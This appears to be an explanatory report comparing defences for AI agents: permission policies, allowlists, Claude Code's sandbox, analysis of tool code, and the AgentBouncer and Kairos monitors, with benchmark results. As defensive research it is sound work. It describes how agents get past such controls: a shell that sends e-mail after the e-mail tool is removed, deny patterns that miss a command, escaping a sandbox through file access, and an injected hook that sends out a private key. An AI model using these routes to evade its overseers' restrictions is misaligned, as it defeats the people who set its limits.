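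Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents undermine the usual way of writing permissions. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can request suitable permissions, and others can check its code against them. An agent has only a request in ordinary language, which may be vague and may change. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on one issue in a software project. The right policy would allow the agent only to open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the user asks for a summary of the issue, which needs different permissions. The agent could start over with an empty context and a new policy, but it would lose what it had learned. If it keeps its context, the policy writer may read hostile text that the agent picked up earlier.

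The objection is strongest for general assistants. The shop's support agent does the same few jobs every day, and its developers can list the tools for those jobs even if they can't predict each customer's request. They will forget some tools, but they can add a missing grant after the first mistaken refusal.

Progent offers partial evidence that a model can draft narrower grants from the request alone. Its first policy, with no later updates, stopped most attacks in AgentDojo without a noticeable loss of completed tasks. Shi and colleagues attribute this to AgentDojo's many tasks with clearly stated goals. Real requests are often less clear, so the first policy might fit them less well.

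Before the agent calls any tool, ClawGuard has a model list the websites, files and commands the task needs, and relies on the user to correct the list. The model hasn't read any outside content yet, so a hostile web page can't influence it. But the user has to predict what the agent will need, and a user who can do that reliably may not need much help from the model.

Christodorescu and colleagues suggest writing policies in languages that allow formal reasoning, so that software can work out how a new policy changes the agent's overall privileges. Progent does this for tool names and arguments by comparing the old and new policies. The comparison shows how permissions change, but somebody still has to decide whether the change is right.

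An organisation can also set outer limits and leave the details to each team or task. ClawGuard has a baseline of denials that no task can override. An organisation could use this baseline to restrict agents to approved internet domains, which would also restrict them to approved remote MCP servers. A local server that communicates through standard input and output has no domain, so it would need a separate rule.

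Progent has fixed policies for the same purpose, and an organisation can rank them above the policies for individual tasks. Shi and colleagues claim that the combined policy never allows more than the organisation's own policy does, but their published algorithm doesn't guarantee this. If no rule in the organisation's policy matches a call, the algorithm checks the task's policy, which can allow the call. The organisation can therefore be sure only that calls it has expressly forbidden stay blocked. Each rule names one tool, so the organisation can't forbid a tool that nobody has thought of.

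To permit only approved servers, the organisation needs a gate that allows a call only when both policies allow it, as the Redpanda proxy does. The servers can enforce part of the limit themselves if they list only the tools that the caller's credentials allow and check those credentials on every call.

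## Permitted tools that can do what refused tools do

Suppose every tool call at the shop now reaches the gate, and the gate refuses any tool that isn't on its allowlist. The developers decide that the support agent should no longer send e-mail, so they take `send_email` off the list. The agent keeps the shell, which it needs for archiving old orders. It can still use the shell to run a script that sends e-mail through a mail service, unless network rules block the connection.

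Neither the gate nor the allowlist has failed here, but the gate decided only on the command that started the script, as in the earlier example of a script that commits code. The difference shows up if the developers count effects instead of calls:

*coverage of effects = effects that the gate decided on ÷ all effects*

In a hypothetical example, the gate approves 100 calls. Of these, 99 go to ordinary functions and have one effect each, and the last runs a script that sends 40 e-mails. Call coverage is 100%, but the gate decides on only 99 of the 139 effects, or 71%.

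Anthropic documents the same limit for files. In the Claude Agent SDK, a developer can forbid edits to a folder called `/secrets`. The rule blocks edits by Claude's file tools and by shell commands that visibly write to the folder, but Anthropic warns that a script "that opens files itself can still write" there. Similarly, developers can restrict Claude Code's web-fetching tool to certain sites, but if the shell is allowed, the agent can use other programs to reach any address.

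An allowlist therefore restricts an agent no more than its most general tool does. Developers can respond by narrowing that tool, analysing what a tool's code can do, or checking actions where they reach the operating system or the network.

### Matching the text of a command

The simplest way to restrict a shell is to allow only certain commands. Claude Code does this by comparing the command's text with a pattern. If a line chains several commands together, each one needs permission. Claude Code also ignores some harmless prefixes, such as a time limit, so that a rule for a test command still matches.

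Anthropic calls patterns that try to limit a command's arguments "fragile". Its example is a rule meant to restrict a download program to GitHub. The rule fails to match if an option comes before the address, if the address uses a different protocol, or if a variable holds the address. A missed match in an allow rule usually just leads to an unnecessary request for approval, but in a deny rule it may let the command run.

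A pattern can also match more than its author intended. Some programs exist to start other programs, so a rule that allows one of them with any arguments allows almost any program to run. Even a rule that matches one exact command doesn't determine what that command will do. A project's test command, for example, runs whatever the test files contain, and the agent may have just edited them.

In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) tested AgentSpec, a set of fixed rules, on a coding agent with an unrestricted shell. One rule refused every use of Python. With the rules in place, 29% of attacks still succeeded, and 26% of harmless tool calls failed when there was no attack. The rules might do better in their original setting, because they assume an agent that works mainly through a Python interpreter. Joos and Pradel had to translate them into shell syntax, and they replaced questions to the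 user with refusals.

The shop has a better option because its agent uses the shell only to archive orders. The developers could replace the shell with a function that accepts only a month and archives that month's orders, so the agent couldn't use it to run a script. A coding agent can't work this way, since running code it has just written is a large part of its job.

### Putting a fixed boundary around the shell

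Claude Code also has a sandbox for shell commands. Anthropic explains that permission rules are checked against a command's text before it runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process and anything it starts. The sandbox therefore restricts a script even if its name looks harmless. If the script tries to connect to a mail service outside the allowed domains, the sandbox blocks the connection or holds it for a decision, depending on the settings.

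The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands, so Claude's file tools and local MCP servers run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. The agent may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, and the retry needs no further approval if an allow rule matches the command. Developers who rely on the sandbox should turn off these retries and set Claude Code not to start without it.

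This sandbox, like other kinds of confinement, needs both file limits and network limits. Anthropic notes that an agent with open file access could escape the sandbox and gain network access. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including credential files. Anthropic also warns that data the agent can read can still leak through any isolation that permits outgoing traffic.

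A fixed boundary also can't distinguish actions by their purpose. Suppose the developers allow the mail service's domain so that a script can download delivery reports. Claude Code's network proxy normally checks only the domain, so the same permission also lets a script send mail.

### Analysing what a tool's code can do

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University examine the program behind a tool instead of its name or description. Their example is a tool that writes a file and also sends usage figures over the network, though its description mentions only the file. The researchers added the hidden reporting themselves to imitate a real data leak.

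Their design combines static analysis with small sandboxes inside the tool:

1. The tool's developer wraps each operation that has an outside effect, such as writing a file, in its own sandbox. The sandbox receives its limits as an extra argument of the tool call.
2. A static analyser follows data through the code and lists every effect the tool could have. The researchers call this list a synopsis.
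3. A second pass checks that every effect has a sandbox and that the code can't alter the limits.
4. The tool server sends the synopsis to the agent's application when they connect.
5. Before each call, the application compares the synopsis with the current policy. It refuses the call or sends it with limits, such as permission to write only in the project folder.
6. As the tool runs, each sandbox checks the actual file path or domain against those limits.

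The analysis alone would refuse too much, because it has to cover every possible file path and can't determine whether a particular write will stay in the project folder. The sandboxes can check the path, but a developer might forget to add a sandbox, and the second pass is meant to catch that omission.

Adam and colleagues built a prototype for tools written in Rust and tested it on one MCP server. They wrote three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one, and replayed recorded sessions under four kinds of protection.

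| Protection | Correct outcomes (of 6) | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | allowed all three harmful versions |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 3 | blocked an intended settings change, allowed two data leaks |
| Code analysis alone | 5 | blocked the intended settings change |
| Analysis with sandboxes | 6 | none |

Six cases can show that the idea works but can't give a failure rate. The researchers also supplied a suitable policy for each prompt, so they didn't test whether anyone could write such policies in practice. They report no measurements of delay. A full system would need proof that the server is running the code the analyser examined, which special hardware could provide.

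The approach is weakest for shell commands. The analyser can read the code of the tool that starts a command, but not the command itself, because the model writes it later. The prototype therefore relies on its run-time limits. It keeps file changes temporary until it has checked them and sends network requests through a proxy that allows only certain domains. These limits can change with each call, which improves on a fixed boundary, but a permitted domain may still offer both harmless and harmful actions.

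Code analysis would be more useful for the colleague's MCP tools, where it could reveal a hidden network connection before the first call. But many MCP servers use Python or JavaScript, and Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals with those languages because code in them is harder to analyse reliably.

### AgentBouncer: judging each system call

AgentBouncer checks actions after the tool has started but before they take effect. It handles the system calls that programs make when they open files, start other programs, manage processes or use the network. The Linux kernel pauses each of these calls while AgentBouncer decides:

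1. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request in the current run.
2. If there is none, it checks a profile of 60 standing permissions for things that most programs need, such as shared system libraries.
3. It then checks whether the language model has already approved a whole folder, or another group of resources, that includes this one.
4. If nothing matches, it asks the language model. The model receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the requested action.
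5. If the answer is no, the action fails with a permission error and the rest of the tool can continue. The agent receives an explanation when the tool finishes.

The model judges whether the action is safe and whether the task needs it. It should refuse anything unsafe, even if the task seems to need it. The less obvious the need, the more certain the model has to be that the action is safe. For example, changing the shell's start-up file could be appropriate if the user asked to add a new program path, but not if the user asked to correct the documentation.

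Network connections need different treatment because a system call shows only a numerical address, and encryption usually hides the content. AgentBouncer forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the model can judge the full address and the content. For other connections, the model receives only the destination's name and port number.

Joos and Pradel tested their system, AgentBouncer, with 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or sending data to an attacker. They delivered each goal in four ways: in the task description, in a malicious tool, in a script already on the machine, and in the project's own code. They combined each of the resulting 340 attacks with an ordinary programming task. The table compares AgentBouncer with other defences they ran on the same agent.

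| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks solved without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | not applicable |
| Fixed rules on tool calls (AgentSpec) | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Safety classifier on tool calls (Llama Guard) | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| Model that compares tool calls with a plan (Drift) | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| Monitor that stops a program after a harmful event (AgentSentinel) | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
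| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |
| AgentBouncer without its language model | 0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |

Drift's results show that checking declared calls does little against hidden effects. It stopped about two-thirds of the attacks in the task description but none in the other three groups, where the tool call looked harmless or the plan included it. Llama Guard stopped most attacks only by refusing so many calls that the agent could hardly work.

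AgentSentinel monitors events inside the machine but reacts after they happen, and in 24 attacks the full harm had occurred by the time it stopped the program. The small differences in solved tasks are weaker evidence, because there were only 85 tasks and each accounts for more than a percentage point.

As AgentBouncer's last row shows, the system without its language model refused everything outside the profile, including file changes that the agent needed. The model made only about 8 of some 28,000 decisions per task, and the profile determined nearly all the rest. Even so, the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60, and model costs rose by 38%. Joos and Pradel estimate that one task would have taken more than 25 hours if the model had made every decision.

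Most of the 36 successful attacks involved actions that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. Five added malicious code to a shell start-up file. The model's input showed that the agent was writing to the file but not what it was writing. In two other cases, a broad permission from earlier in the run covered the harmful action.

The test may slightly overstate how well AgentBouncer works. Joos and Pradel say the model's instructions contain only general guidelines, but these tell it to protect password files, SSH keys and credentials, and some of the attacks target such files. The researchers also chose the attacks in advance, so the 10.6% doesn't show how AgentBouncer would do against someone who kept adapting an attack to get past it.

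### Kairos: holding an effect until more is known

AgentBouncer has to decide on each action immediately, even when only a later action would show whether the first was harmful. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that follows a web guide while setting up a software project. One step in the guide is to install a hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a new version of the code. This hook tries to send out a private key the first time it runs, but many projects use hooks, so refusing them all would block legitimate work.

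Kairos can wait for that evidence. The agent runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. It can affect the outside world only through its working folder, the network and the terminal where it receives its task. Kairos controls these channels from outside the virtual machine, so a script's effects reach it in the same form as those of any other tool. For each effect, its policy gives one of three answers:

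*decision(effect) =*

- *refuse*, if a rule forbids the effect;
- *release*, if the details that steer it come from trusted sources and its destination may receive the data;
- *defer*, in all other cases.

The details that steer an effect include the recipient of a message or the command to run. If the policy defers an effect, Kairos proceeds as follows:

1. It saves a file change to a separate copy that only the agent can see. If the agent wants to send a request that changes something elsewhere, Kairos holds the request and returns a stand-in reply. It can't hold a request for information this way, because the agent needs the real answer, so that decision has to come first.
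2. The agent continues its work, and Kairos holds later effects together with the first.
3. Before any of them becomes irreversible, a language model or a person reviews the task and everything the agent has done since.
4. If the reviewer approves, Kairos applies the changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards them and tells the agent.

In the example, Kairos holds the hook while the agent continues. When the hook tries to send the key, the policy refuses, and the reviewer then discards the hook. The reviewer decides only on deferred effects and can't override the policy's refusals.

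Holding related effects also addresses a problem that Adam and colleagues raise about their own design. A task may be left half finished if a sandbox refuses a change after the tool has already made several others. They suggest treating all the changes for one request as a unit, and Kairos does something close to this.

Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo, using GPT-4.1 as both agent and reviewer. They compared it with other defences, including CaMeL, which fixes a plan before the agent reads outside content.

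| Defence on AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, refusing everything it would defer | about the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The policy provides most of the security, and the option to defer recovers the lost work. Progent did worse here than in its developers' tests, where at most 2.5% of attacks succeeded with GPT-4o. The figures aren't directly comparable because the model and test set-up differed, but the gap is a reason to be careful with any defence that only its developers have tested.

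Holding effects reduces task completion more when later steps depend on those effects. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, Kairos reduced successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed during attacks fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. In another test, an attacker that rewrote its messages over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases with the defence and 52.4% without it. The attacks that succeeded despite the defence targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

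None of these attack results tests the virtual machine's boundary, because the benchmarks only simulate their tools. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each simulated tool call into an event for Kairos. They also declared which argument of each tool named its destination, information that Kairos wouldn't have at the real boundary. The results support the method for deciding on effects, but they don't show how well it would work on requests from a script the agent had written.

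The team tested the boundary itself only for speed. The boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each web request. In the AgentDojo tests, the reviewer increased token use by 18% on ordinary tasks and 34% during attacks.

### Knowing the purpose or seeing the effect

A gate at the tool call receives the action's declared purpose. If the call is `refund`, the gate can compare the amount with the order and refuse a refund that is too large. But if the call is a command that runs a script, the gate can't observe what the script does after the command is approved. A monitor at the system boundary can observe the script's request to the payment service, but it doesn't receive the declared purpose, so it has to infer whether the request is the refund the customer asked for.

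The table compares the three positions on some of the shop's actions. The entries follow from the designs, and nobody has tested them at a shop.

| What the shop wants to check | Gate at the tool call | AgentBouncer | Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tool the model called, and why | tool and arguments | tool, arguments and stated reason | has to infer them from the task and the agent's effects |
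| A file that a script writes | not visible | location but not content | location and content, if it is in the working folder |
| An e-mail that a script sends through a web service | not visible | address and content of the request | address and content of the request |
| What a remote tool server does with a request | not visible | not visible | not visible |

AgentBouncer gets some of both kinds of information because the agent's software reports each tool call to it. This information helps the model judge an action, but an attacker may influence the text the model relies on. Attacks that placed instructions in the user's task succeeded 14% of the time, compared with 7% for other attacks. Kairos needs no reports from the agent, so it can monitor a closed product, but its reviewer has less information about each action.

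Kairos also recognises sensitive data by looking for the same text in outgoing effects. If the agent deliberately encodes a customer's address, Kairos may not recognise it and may release it to a destination that shouldn't have it. Hempel and colleagues exclude such disguises from their claims about which effects Kairos should release, and guarantee only that every effect must pass through Kairos first.

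Neither system would automatically enforce the shop's ban on e-mail, because the ban is in the gate's allowlist, which neither system reads. If a customer asks about a parcel, an e-mail to her about it looks useful and harmless, so a language model might well approve it. The developers would have to repeat the ban as a rule about effects, such as one that blocks the mail service's address. Both systems support such rules, although their main tests didn't include any.

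Hempel and colleagues consider checks on tool calls and checks at the boundary complementary. The shop needs both, because its refund function needs a gate that understands orders and amounts, while its shell needs limits on what programs can reach. These limits don't need a language model. Joos and Pradel accept that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern, and archiving orders is such a task. If the developers can't replace the shell with a function, they could give the shell access to the archive folder but no network connection, so a script could still run but couldn't send the e-mail.
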